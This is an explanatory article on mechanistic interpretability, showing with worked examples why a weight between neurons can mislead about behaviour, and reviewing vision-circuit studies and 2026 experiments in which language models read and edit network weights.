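# Inferring what a neural network does from the weights between its neurons

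## Neurons, weights and the inference under test

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Instead of setting these by hand, engineers choose a training procedure that adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good. How the trained network arrives at an output is an open question, even for its makers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to answer this question by analysing the parts of trained networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace its modern form to studies of image-recognition networks between 2017 and 2020, though researchers were examining the insides of much smaller networks in the 1980s.

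Researchers often infer how one neuron affects a later one from the weight between them. A large positive weight suggests that the first neuron excites the second, and a large negative weight suggests inhibition. This method is appealing because weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can inspect them without running the network. But the inference can be wrong, because a neuron they didn't examine may cancel the effect.

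### Neurons, weights and thresholds

An artificial neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products together with a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. In many networks that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

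A negative bias acts as a threshold. With a bias of −1, the neuron outputs zero until the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds 1, then outputs the excess. Neurons are arranged in layers, and in the simplest design each layer takes its inputs from the one before. The first layer of a vision network receives the pixels of an image, and the last produces a score for each possible answer. Without the ReLU, a stack of layers would amount to a single weighted sum. The ReLU makes the effect of any one weight depend on which neurons are above their thresholds.

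Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, built a research programme on reading these weights. They studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and described it in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a single neuron or a weighted combination of neurons in a layer (a direction in the layer's activations) that responds to a describable property of the input, such as a floppy ear. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them. They argued that the weight between two features has a meaning once a researcher knows what each feature responds to: "You can literally read meaningful algorithms off of the weights." Their main example was a family of neurons that detect curves, though even there they acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

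### An example with three units

Call any part of a network that an explanation treats as a single element a unit. Suppose that unit A feeds unit B with weight +2. A also feeds a unit C with weight +1. C has a threshold of 1, and feeds B with weight −2. Judged by the direct weight alone, B grows in proportion to A. What B actually receives is

2A − 2 max(0, A − 1)

| Activation of A | By the direct route | Activation of C | By way of C | B receives | B receives if C's threshold is 0 |
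|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

The simple reading is exactly right up to A = 1. Beyond that, further increases in A raise B by one route and lower it equally by the other, so B stays at 2. A researcher who tested the claim only on inputs that activate A weakly would confirm it every time. If C's threshold is 0, the two routes cancel for every positive value of A, so A has no influence on B despite the weight of +2 between them.

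The weight of +2 correctly describes the direct connection throughout, but it is a mistake to infer B's behaviour from that connection without looking at C. Nobody would make this mistake with three units, but the five small language models in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, and a researcher studying them has to decide which units to leave out.

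### Direct and total effect

There are two answers to the question of how much A matters to B, and the theory of causation distinguishes them. The direct effect is the change in B when A changes and every other unit keeps its original value. The total effect is the change in B when A changes and everything after A recomputes. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write these definitions out for language models. Let Y be the target, Z the altered unit, z′ its new value, M all the other units and m their original values. With "do" standing for an intervention that forces a unit to a value:

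total effect = Y(do(Z = z′)) − Y

direct effect = Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)) − Y

In the example, when A = 3, B receives an input of 2. We then force A to 0. To measure the direct effect, we hold C at 2, so it still contributes −4 and B's input drops from 2 to −4, a change of −6. To measure the total effect, we let C recompute. It falls to 0, so B's input drops from 2 to 0, a change of −2. The indirect effect, which runs through C, is the total effect minus the direct effect, or +4.

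Weights give "the direct effect of each unit on another in every context", in the words of *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a study of a one-layer network. Statements about what a network does are nearly always about total effects, which also include indirect effects. Inferring behaviour from a weight is therefore safe only where the indirect effects are small or known.

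The difference between direct and total effects is sometimes small. *Successor Heads* (2023) examined parts of language models that continue ordered sequences, such as the days of the week. The figure for that job was 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect when the researchers used the same method of intervention for both. But inspecting the direct connection could not have established beforehand that the two would agree. McGrath and colleagues give a two-line model, y = x + f(x) with f(x) = −x, in which x feeds y with weight 1 but changing x does not change y. This is the three-unit example with C's threshold at 0.

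### Three kinds of ablation

The usual way to measure a total effect is ablation, which means replacing a unit's output with another value, running the rest of the network, and seeing what changes. Researchers mostly use one of three replacements, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes. Zero ablation substitutes 0, mean ablation substitutes the unit's average output over a set of inputs, and resample ablation substitutes its output on another input, drawn at random.

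The choice can decide the result. Let A in the example take the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and ablate it on an input where it stands at 3:

- Zero ablation lowers B from 2 to 0.
- Mean ablation sets A to 1.5, so C becomes 0.5 and B receives 3 − 1 = 2. Nothing changes, and A looks irrelevant.
- Resample ablation leaves B at 2 for three of the four possible draws and lowers it to 0 for the other, an average change of −0.5.

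Li and Janson point out that ablating a unit in a real network deletes the information it carried but may also insert false information, which they call spoofing. Later parts of the network may respond as if to a different input, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To estimate the effect, they searched for the constant replacement value that does the least damage and compared that minimum with the damage from the standard methods. They tested GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, on completing a sentence with the right one of two names. For the median component, the minimum damage was 11.1% of the damage under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resample ablation. Most of the damage the standard methods measured for that component therefore came from the replacement value, not from the loss of information about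 the input.

An ablation score is hard to interpret without knowing what replaced the missing unit, and zero is often the harshest replacement. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives the usual explanation: an average preserves the part of the unit's contribution that is the same on every input, whereas zero removes that too and can push later parts of the network into unfamiliar states. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits that kept an accuracy of 0.14 to 0.68 under mean ablation, while zero ablation made the larger models collapse almost completely.

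### Attention, the residual stream and layer normalisation

Most recent work concerns language models, nearly all of which are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a long list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each layer as computing something from that list and adding the result back to it. The running sum is called the residual stream. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. A final matrix converts it into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

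Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers alternate with attention layers. An MLP layer consists of neurons of the kind described above, each working on one token at a time. An attention layer consists of heads, which carry information between tokens. A head computes a vector from each token's residual stream, averages these vectors across the current and earlier tokens, and adds a transformed version of the average to the current token's stream. Fixed weights determine what a head copies and in what form, but the head computes the proportion it takes from each token, called the attention pattern, afresh for every text.

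Every layer adds to the same sum, so a unit can affect units in any later layer, not just the next one. Researchers calculate a "virtual weight" for such a long-range connection by multiplying the matrices between the two units. This design also creates more opportunities for cancellation, because every layer between A and B, and every layer after B, may contain a unit that acts as C does.

Layer normalisation is one more operation that comes between the weight and its effect. Before a layer takes in the residual stream, the network subtracts the average of the stream's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, which keeps the values in a steady range. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, write the resulting input to a neuron as

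z = (c₁k₁ + c₂k₂ + …) / Z + b

where each c is the activation of an earlier unit, each k is the strength of that unit's connection to the neuron, and Z is the standard deviation. What an earlier unit contributes is thus c times k divided by Z, and the weights supply only k. Moreover, Z depends on the whole stream. If some unrelated part doubles it, every contribution to the neuron halves, including those from units with which that part has no connection. Elhage and colleagues set the difficulty aside by folding the fixed part of the operation into the neighbouring weights and ignoring the variable scale. McGrath and colleagues hold Z at the value it had in the actual run. Both are reasonable conventions for studying direct effects, and both leave out whatever a unit does by changing Z.

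### More features than neurons

So far A and B have been units with a known meaning, but individual neurons often don't have one. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and call such neurons polysemantic. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that can't be considered separately.

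The leading explanation is superposition: a network stores more features than it has neurons, or more than its residual stream has dimensions, by letting them overlap. For example, a layer can store three features in two numbers by assigning them three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. To detect a feature, a later neuron measures how far the stored point lies along that feature's direction. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for the first and −0.5 for each of the others. A ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the first feature is recovered without error. When two features are present together, the reading for each is 0.5 instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works only if features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) includes this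 condition in its statement of the hypothesis. In a space of many dimensions, a network can store far more features relative to the number of dimensions, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with that number.

Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars from windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same picture, so the network can still distinguish them in later layers.

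To get from neurons back to features, researchers train a second, small network to express a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary of directions, and treat those items as the features. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both work this way. The combination doesn't capture everything in the activations. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced one set of activations in OpenAI's GPT-4 with a reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million items, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

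### The argument and its premises

The inference can now be set out as an argument. It starts from an observation, that the weight from A to B is large and positive, and concludes that A's feature promotes B's, and so promotes whatever behaviour B supports. Five premises have to hold in between:

1. Both units are correctly labelled.
2. The number that the researcher read off describes the connection between them.
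3. The network uses the connection on real inputs.
4. No other part cancels A's contribution on the way into B, or erases B's contribution afterwards.
5. The account still holds when someone alters the network.

Sharkey and colleagues urge researchers to treat any interpretation as a hypothesis until they have tested it, and criticize the field for often presenting hypotheses as conclusions. Splitting the argument up this way lets researchers say which part of it a given test supports.

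The weights themselves help least with labelling. *Visualizing Weights* observes that every weight and activation in a network can be inspected, and that the hard part is determining what they represent. Researchers usually label a unit by collecting the inputs that activate it most, so the label can depend on which dataset the inputs come from. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on BERT, an early language model from Google, in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction when the example sentences came from different datasets.

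The second premise often involves an approximation. In InceptionV1, a connection between two neurons may be a grid of 25 weights, one for each relative position in the image, so A can excite B from one place and inhibit it from another. Many of these connections also pass through an intermediate layer. The published grids are made by multiplying the weights into and out of that layer, which, as Olah and colleagues note, ignores the ReLU in between. In transformers, layer normalisation and the attention pattern raise the same problem.

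A real connection from A to B can also have no effect, if A is never active on the inputs where B could respond. Knittel and Pfister therefore rank connections by the square of the connection strength times the variance of the earlier unit's normalised activation, so a strong connection from a unit that hardly varies ranks near the bottom. Superposition makes connections with no effect likely, because features that share dimensions acquire weights to one another whether or not those weights serve a purpose. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard these interference weights as a central obstacle to moving from explanations of single examples to an account of the whole network.

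The fourth premise fails in the three-unit example, and similar cancellations occur in trained networks. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a feature that is strongly active only on line breaks, yet whose largest positive incoming weights come from a token's position in the text. Position also affects the feature through attention, and the two contributions add up to a roughly constant amount. Someone reading the position weights would have taken the feature for a position detector. A later unit can also erase what B added to the residual stream by adding its negative, because the stream is a sum. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, perhaps to free space for other uses.

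The first four premises are enough to describe the intact network on ordinary inputs. The fifth is needed to act on that description by deleting a unit, editing a weight or steering the model, which means adding a feature to its activations to change what it does. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, use a feature's links to later parts as a guide to whether steering with it will work. For Olah and colleagues, understanding a circuit includes being able to predict what editing its weights will do. That prediction can fail even when the description is correct, because some networks show self-repair, in which later parts make up for one that a researcher has removed. In the three-unit example, B levels off at 2 in the intact network, but if C is deleted, B receives 6 when A = 3, as the direct weight alone would have predicted.

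## Reading a vision network's algorithm from its weights

The most detailed case for inferring behaviour from weights comes from studies of InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a talk about these studies, Olah divides the work into understanding the neurons correctly and then understanding the weights between them. Weights in the first layer are easy to interpret because they multiply pixels, but the meaning of a deeper weight depends on the labels of the neurons at both ends. Olah's team understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with about 80% coverage in the early layers.

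Much of the evidence concerns curve detectors. Researchers disagreed about whether neurons respond to describable properties of images at all. *Curve Detectors*, a paper from the same project, explains that curves made a good test case because most researchers already accepted that networks learn to detect edges, and a curve is only a modest step beyond an edge. Artificial curves are also easy to generate, which makes experiments simple.

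### How earlier neurons build a curve detector

Olah and colleagues studied a family of neurons in an early layer that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds to one orientation, and together they cover the full circle. They respond slightly more when other lines run perpendicular to the curve, and when its two sides have different colours.

Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors from earlier layers. Each connection is a 5×5 grid of weights. An earlier detector's contribution is the sum of its activations at the 25 positions, each multiplied by the weight for that position.

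When the two detectors have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, with zero or small negative weights around them. A curve in the right place activates the earlier detector along this arc, so the products of activations and weights add up to a large number. A shape that only crosses the arc overlaps the positive weights at one or two positions and contributes little. When the two detectors have opposite orientations, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve that bends the other way lowers the later neuron's activation.

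If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights in the grids are often stronger on the side of the arc that better matches the earlier detector. A working curve detector would need this, because the direction of a curve changes along its length. The pattern also rotates with the orientation of the later detector. A convolutional network's design makes it reuse the same weights at every position in the image, but not at different angles, so training produced the same arrangement separately for each orientation. That would be a strange coincidence if the arrangement had no function.

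### Seven arguments for the label

Olah and colleagues offer seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four of them come from observing the neurons' responses and do not use the weights between neurons as evidence:

- Feature visualisation: they repeatedly adjusted an image to raise a neuron's activation, and reliably got curves. Everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation, so curves cause the response and do not merely accompany the cause. The method can miss causes that produce a weaker response.
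- Dataset examples: the photographs that activate a neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation, and those that activate it moderately contain imperfect or slightly rotated curves. This makes a second common cause unlikely, at least among the photographs in the dataset.
- Synthetic examples: the neurons respond to drawn curves near their own orientation, and do not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. This excludes the most obvious rival labels.
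- Joint tuning: when the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its response faded and the neuron for the next orientation took over. The members of the family therefore detect rotated versions of the same thing.

These arguments are stronger together. Olah's talk describes a neuron for which the photographs that activate it most all show dog heads. Based on the photographs alone, the neuron could be detecting snouts, or a kind of fur that grows only on heads. The optimised image shows eyes, a snout and fur arranged as a head, which supports the view that the neuron detects whole dog heads.

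The remaining three arguments rest on weights. The fifth is that the weights into a curve detector form a recognisable method for detecting curves. This can rule out rival causes that no experiment has tested, because the weights apply to every possible image. If an unrelated texture also strongly activated the neuron, we would expect a large weight from a texture detector. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of a second cause, but they could not explain many of the smaller weights. Each earlier neuron adds another grid of 25 weights, and many small contributions might add up. Ruling out a second cause completely would therefore require a limit on how large their sum could be for any image.

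The sixth argument is that the network uses its curve detectors. They feed later neurons that respond to circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature, and the weights into those neurons are arranged as one would expect. This is evidence that the curve detectors don't respond to curves merely by accident. But the argument assumes the later neurons are labelled correctly. If a supposed circle detector actually detects something else, its weights no longer support the claim that the neurons feeding it detect curves.

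The seventh is a reimplementation. Olah describes writing a short Python program that set the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, building up to curve detectors. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared these neurons with InceptionV1's own on synthetic curves and found similar responses across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, since a serious mistake in an early layer would spoil every layer built on it. The result shows that the proposed method is sufficient to detect curves, but not that InceptionV1 uses only that method. Different weights can produce similar responses, and a comparison on synthetic curves would not reveal a secondary cause of the neurons' responses that occurs only in photographs.

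This evidence supports the conclusions of Olah and colleagues that curves cause these neurons to fire, that each neuron has its own orientation, and that any other cause must be rare or weak. They used the same seven methods, with some changes, on neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other, and that later help to detect object boundaries. In terms of the five premises, the seven arguments support the labels well and give some support to the claim that the network uses the connections. They provide much less evidence about whether a curve detector changes the network's final answer, which depends on every layer after it.

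### Dog heads facing left and right

A circuit for recognising dogs shows how weights can explain a longer computation. InceptionV1 has to distinguish over a hundred breeds, and many of its neurons respond to parts of dogs. Olah and colleagues traced one circuit across four layers. In three of those layers, the circuit has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, which inhibit each other at each step. Both pathways excite the neurons at the end of the circuit, which respond to a head facing either way.

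The grids of weights also specify where the parts have to be. Some neurons respond to a head with a neck, and their weights from the head detectors are positive only on the side where the head should be. At the final step, the positive regions for left-facing and right-facing heads extend from the centre in different directions, so that the snouts end up at the same point. The weights show that the network also learned to respond to how the parts are arranged, though it could have used a simpler method, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout.

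A simplified version shows what the inhibition does. Let l and r be the evidence for a left-facing and a right-facing head, and let every weight be +1 or −1:

L = max(0, l − r)

R = max(0, r − l)

H = L + R

If one of l and r is 1 and the other is 0, then H = 1. If both are 1, the pathways cancel and H = 0. Olah and colleagues therefore describe the real circuit as having some properties of an exclusive or, a logical operation that is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

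Raising l raises H while l is larger than r. When r is larger, raising l lowers R through the inhibitory connection from l to R and leaves L at zero, so H falls. A researcher who looked only at the positive weights from l to L and from L to H would probably conclude that evidence for a left-facing head promotes H in both cases. In InceptionV1 this reversal is probably less stark, because parts of a head also influence the later neurons by more direct routes than the two pathways.

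### A car feature inside dog neurons

Each layer in the dog circuit passes on features that have a clear label, but the layer after the car detector does not. The car detector combines windows at the top with wheels at the bottom, and the next layer spreads the detector's output over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

A researcher could label the car neuron correctly, measure a positive weight to a dog neuron correctly, and conclude that the network treats cars as evidence of dogs. An invented example shows why this would be a mistake. Let c be the strength of the car feature, and let d₁ and d₂ be the strengths of two dog features that do not occur together. Two neurons in the next layer compute

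D₁ = d₁ + c

D₂ = d₂ + c

A neuron in the layer after that can recover the first dog feature as max(0, D₁ − D₂), and another can recover the car as max(0, D₁ + D₂ − 1). Four images give the following results:

| Image | D₁ | D₂ | Recovered dog feature | Recovered car feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of dog | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Second kind of dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
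| Car and first kind of dog | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The car excites D₁ with a weight of +1, but it has no effect on the recovered dog feature because the contribution through D₂ cancels it. A researcher can discover this only by reading the outgoing weights of D₁ and D₂ together. The last row shows the drawback of this arrangement, which is that the car reading is twice what it should be when a dog and a car appear in the same image.

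The car neuron itself was easy to interpret, so a clear label in one layer does not guarantee clear labels in the next. Olah and colleagues had hoped to break networks down into small circuits and then combine the explanations, but superposition makes that harder.

### Predicting the result of an edit

Olah and colleagues require an explanation to predict the effect of editing weights. If an explanation fits the existing weights but predicts the wrong result after an edit, it is mistaken or incomplete.

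Olah reports a test of this kind on the dog circuit. Removing the detector for a right-facing head and neck made the network misclassify right-facing animals. The two-pathway explanation predicts this result, which would have been surprising if the neuron were idle or if other neurons had fully replaced it. The restriction to right-facing animals is informative because deleting almost any useful neuron causes some errors. A quantitative version of the test would compare the error rates for left-facing and right-facing animals under the same edit.

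Changing single weights would also test the explanation in more detail than removing a whole neuron. In the simplified circuit above, setting the two inhibitory weights to zero turns H into l + r, so an image with equal evidence for both directions should produce 2 instead of 0. An image of one head should produce the same value as before. A researcher who had misunderstood the role of the inhibition would be unlikely to predict both results.

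### Language models that read and repair networks

Labelling thousands of neurons by hand takes years. In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues tested whether a language model could do some of this work. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, they gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, the weights of small networks as text. In the simplest test, it had to identify which video game a network plays from 17,253 of the network's weights, without using tools. It answered Breakout, with 99% confidence. In other tests, it had to repair a network, write one from scratch, or improve a small language model.

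*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the study with Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model. Kundu trained new networks for seven of the eight experiments, ran most tasks several times, and wrote the grading rules before the first request. Kundu also included ten untrained networks to see whether Claude would claim to find a purpose where there was none. Claude correctly identified all ten as untrained.

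| Task | GPT-6 Astra (Takehi and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5.5 (Kundu) | Change in the set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the game a network plays | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts; 3 of 4 games | Game console's memory instead of a labelled grid |
| Name the language a small model learned from | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts, with "English" every time | Similar models, more attempts |
| Find the attention heads that copy earlier text | Exact in 3 of 3 models | Included the right head in 15 of 15 attempts, sometimes with extra ones | Similar models, more attempts |
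| Pick the model that repeats the user's suggested answer | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts | Claude also had the vocabulary and output layer |
| Repair a failing game-playing network | Success in all 1,024 test episodes | 99.9% to 100% success in five attempts | A different driving task |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B at mathematics | 7.9% to 48.1% | 6.7% to 58.1% | Same model; Claude also received summaries of activations |

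The game-naming result depends on the weights. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the original test three times with each model, and both named the right game in 12 of 12 cases. When the numbers within each matrix were shuffled, both models did no better than chance. But in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) pointed out that the prompt labelled the inputs with names such as "agent" and "moving objects". With these labels, three lines of code can map the largest first-layer weights to show where the player and the other objects appear on the board, and a person could recognise most of the games from that map. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three newly invented games, Astra recovered the layout of the board but mostly missed the rules, including what each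 action did.

Olah drew this distinction between the first layer and the rest. The first layer's inputs have a known meaning, so its weights can be read immediately. Kundu's version removed the layout by giving the networks the 128 bytes of a game console's memory. Claude correctly identified the bytes with unusually large weights, but it named the game by recalling published lists of what each byte stores. For Ms. Pac-Man, it found the important bytes but did not recall a list that matched them, and it failed in all five attempts.

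Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, tested image classifiers, which are closer to InceptionV1. Claude Opus 5.5 received about 125,000 weights from a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It identified the collection with 90% confidence and noticed that the final weights separated four outputs (the vehicles, in the standard class order) from the other six (the animals). Ahmed then renumbered the outputs, which doesn't change the network's accuracy. Claude found the same division in its new place but still named the classes in the standard order, and every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. When given a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy, Claude described animal photographs and named the output for trees "frog". It measured the structure correctly but took the labels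 from memory. Most of these tests were single runs, and Claude had no calculator, so following every weight through the middle layers may not have been feasible.

Claude did better at finding the copying heads. Kundu withheld the input and output layers and prohibited running the model, so Claude had to multiply weight matrices and look for a pattern that copying would require. In every attempt, the heads it named had higher measured copying scores than those it did not name. Researchers already knew what the weights of a copying head look like, which may explain why the task was easier than describing an unfamiliar network.

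### When a repair works for another reason

A network can be repaired without any understanding of its trained weights, even though a successful repair resembles the editing test that Olah and colleagues proposed. Kundu gave Claude a network that had to drive a car out of a valley. The car always pushed right and never reached the flag, because its engine was too weak to climb the slope directly. Claude diagnosed this correctly, and its five edits raised the success rate from 0% to between 99.9% and 100%. Claude also edited a network that kept a lunar lander hovering and never landed it. With the best edit, the lander came down between the flags in 85.6% of episodes.

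In all ten edits, Claude wrote a textbook controller into a few neurons instead of correcting the circuit that training had produced, and in nine it disconnected the trained neurons. Its diagnoses were more informative than its repairs. For example, it stated that the lander's network responded strongly to vertical speed and barely to height, and Kundu's measurements confirmed this. But even the diagnoses did not come from the weights alone, because the prompt also contained the task's source code and a recording of one failed episode.

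The edit to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, raises the same problem. The unedited model often repeats itself until it runs out of space, which happened in 93% of its answers on a mathematics test. Astra could run the model on batches of text, up to 50 times. Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the method from the published logs. Astra wrote four pairs of texts, each with a productive and a repetitive version, and compared the average activations. The difference gave a direction u in the residual stream that is associated with looping. It then edited columns of weights in two MLP layers. For a column w, the edit is

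w → w − α(u · w)u

where u has length 1. With α = 1, the column no longer writes anything along u. With α = 6, which Astra finally chose for 64 columns in each layer, a contribution of +1 along u becomes −5, so the layer pushes the model away from looping.

On practice problems, editing every column with α = 1 raised accuracy from about 9% to 33%, while the same kind of edit along a random direction reached only 12.5%. This control is good evidence that the direction matters, but weaker evidence about which weights cause the looping. Barry chose the columns with a standard optimisation method and got almost the same scores by changing an eighth as many weights.

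Kundu's replication did not change the direction. In the best run, Claude multiplied all the output scores by 0.68, which makes the model's word choice more random, lowered the score of "Wait", and raised the score of the marker that ends the reasoning. Accuracy rose from 6.7% to 58.1%. The scaling alone raised it to 20.9%, a little over a quarter of the gain. Astra's and Claude's edits changed different weights and both stopped most of the looping, so we cannot tell from the improvement alone where the looping comes from. Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that the original study made one run for each budget of forward passes, and that 25 passes had raised accuracy to only 14.1%.

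### Networks with no unexplained weights

Astra also wrote game-playing networks from scratch, like the hand-written curve detectors but without a trained network to copy. Its original Breakout network scored 517, and Goworek and colleagues obtained 514, 550 and 307 in three further runs. They then asked Astra and Claude to translate one of these networks back into an ordinary program. The two models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the researchers tested. Both also matched Astra's stated design, in which two neurons track the ball's direction, four predict where it will land, and the next layer moves the paddle there. Neither model found any connection to the bricks.

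The weights can be read exactly in this case because almost all of them are zero. Only 815 of the original network's 20,486 weights are nonzero. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) reports a similar pattern in 21 language-task networks written by AI, where 99% of the parameters are exactly zero and most of the others are small whole numbers or powers of two. Training produces denser networks. In a trained Breakout network that Goworek and colleagues examined for comparison, nearly every weight was nonzero and the median size was 0.08. As in InceptionV1, a reader of that network would have to decide which of the small weights to ignore.

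## Weights between units that are not adjacent

No single weight connects units that are several layers apart, so researchers calculate one by multiplying the weights along each route between the units and adding up the products. The argument's second premise is that this number describes the connection. This premise can be false because the calculation leaves out every intermediate step that is not an addition or a multiplication by a fixed number.

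### Multiplying weights across layers

Suppose that A feeds a layer of intermediate neurons, which in turn feed B. The calculated connection is

weight from A to B = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

where a₁ is the weight from A to the first intermediate neuron and b₁ is the weight from that neuron to B. Multiplying the two layers' weight matrices gives this number for every pair of units at once. Researchers who study vision networks call it an expanded weight. As *Visualizing Weights* explains, they usually compute it as a gradient, which is the rate at which B changes as A changes, after replacing each non-linear step with the closest linear one.

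In a ReLU network, the gradient is a similar sum but includes only the intermediate neurons that are above their thresholds on the current input. The expanded weight includes all intermediate neurons, so it can add together effects that never occur at the same time.

Expanded weights are often clearer than the individual weights behind them. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects patches with a black-and-white centre, and its strongest inputs come from five neurons that distinguish black and white from colour. The expanded weights from one layer further back show that together these inputs detect an absence of colour in the centre. Expanded weights also let researchers skip InceptionV1's bottleneck layers, which compress many features into a few neurons that are hard to label.

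### A boundary detector whose weights cancel

The method fails on a neuron that detects vertical boundaries between objects. Some of its inputs come from neurons that respond to fine texture on one side and coarse texture on the other. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen of these neurons, which often respond where a sharply focused object stands in front of a blurred background. Fine texture excites such a neuron on one side and inhibits it on the other, and coarse texture does the reverse. The boundary detector receives positive weights both from neurons that respond to fine texture on the left and from those that respond to it on the right, since either arrangement can indicate a boundary.

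A simplified version shows what happens when we multiply these weights. Let f and g be the amounts of fine texture on the left and on the right:

P = max(0, f − g)

Q = max(0, g − f)

B = P + Q

The route from f to B through P contributes 1 × 1 = 1 to the expanded weight, and the route through Q contributes −1 × 1 = −1. The total is 0, and the total for g is also 0.

| f | g | P | Q | B | Change in B per unit of f | Expanded weight from f to B |
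|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1 | 0 |

The effect of f depends on which side is stronger, as in the simplified dog circuit, which has the same formulas. The expanded weight is zero because it adds the two cases, which cancel, although P and Q are never active on the same image. *Visualizing Weights* reports this cancellation in the real network for a fine-texture neuron two layers before the boundary detector.

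Here the cancellation occurs only in the researcher's calculation, whereas in the three-unit example the two routes offset each other in the network's output. One unit can therefore influence another even when the expanded weight between them is zero.

*Visualizing Weights* proposes three remedies. They give the following results in the simplified circuit:

- The largest achievable gradient, over all possible inputs, is +1. This shows that f can excite B, though not how often it does, and finding the inhibition requires a separate search for the most negative gradient.
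- The gradient on one example is exact for that image: +1 for the first row of the table and −1 for the last. It says nothing about other images.
- Factoring the gradients over many examples means collecting them from a set of images and looking for a few patterns that account for most of them. Here there are two: f excites while g inhibits, and the reverse. A case that is missing from the images will also be missing from the result.

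Factoring the weights themselves does not solve the problem. For a boundary detector, this tends to put neurons for both directions into one component, which mixes the two cases again. A simpler precaution is to add up positive and negative influences separately, as *High-Low Frequency Detectors* does. In the simplified circuit, this gives +1 and −1 instead of 0. The paper acknowledges that removing the non-linear steps does not approximate the network's behaviour well. It removes them to estimate what would happen downstream if the intermediate neurons fired, but whether they fire depends on the image.

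### Virtual weights in transformers

In InceptionV1, a signal that crosses several layers passes through neurons with thresholds, but a transformer's residual stream lets a signal reach later layers without passing through them. Suppose the stream has only two numbers, unit A adds (2, 1) times its activation to them, and a later unit B weights them by (1, −1). The virtual weight from A to B is the dot product, 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1. The calculation is the same whether B is one layer after A or twenty.

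This number is exact for the direct route, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation. That rescaling affects all contributions to a given neuron at one token equally, so researchers can compare them with one another. Elhage and colleagues point out that routes through different sets of layers are harder to compare, because each may have been rescaled by different amounts.

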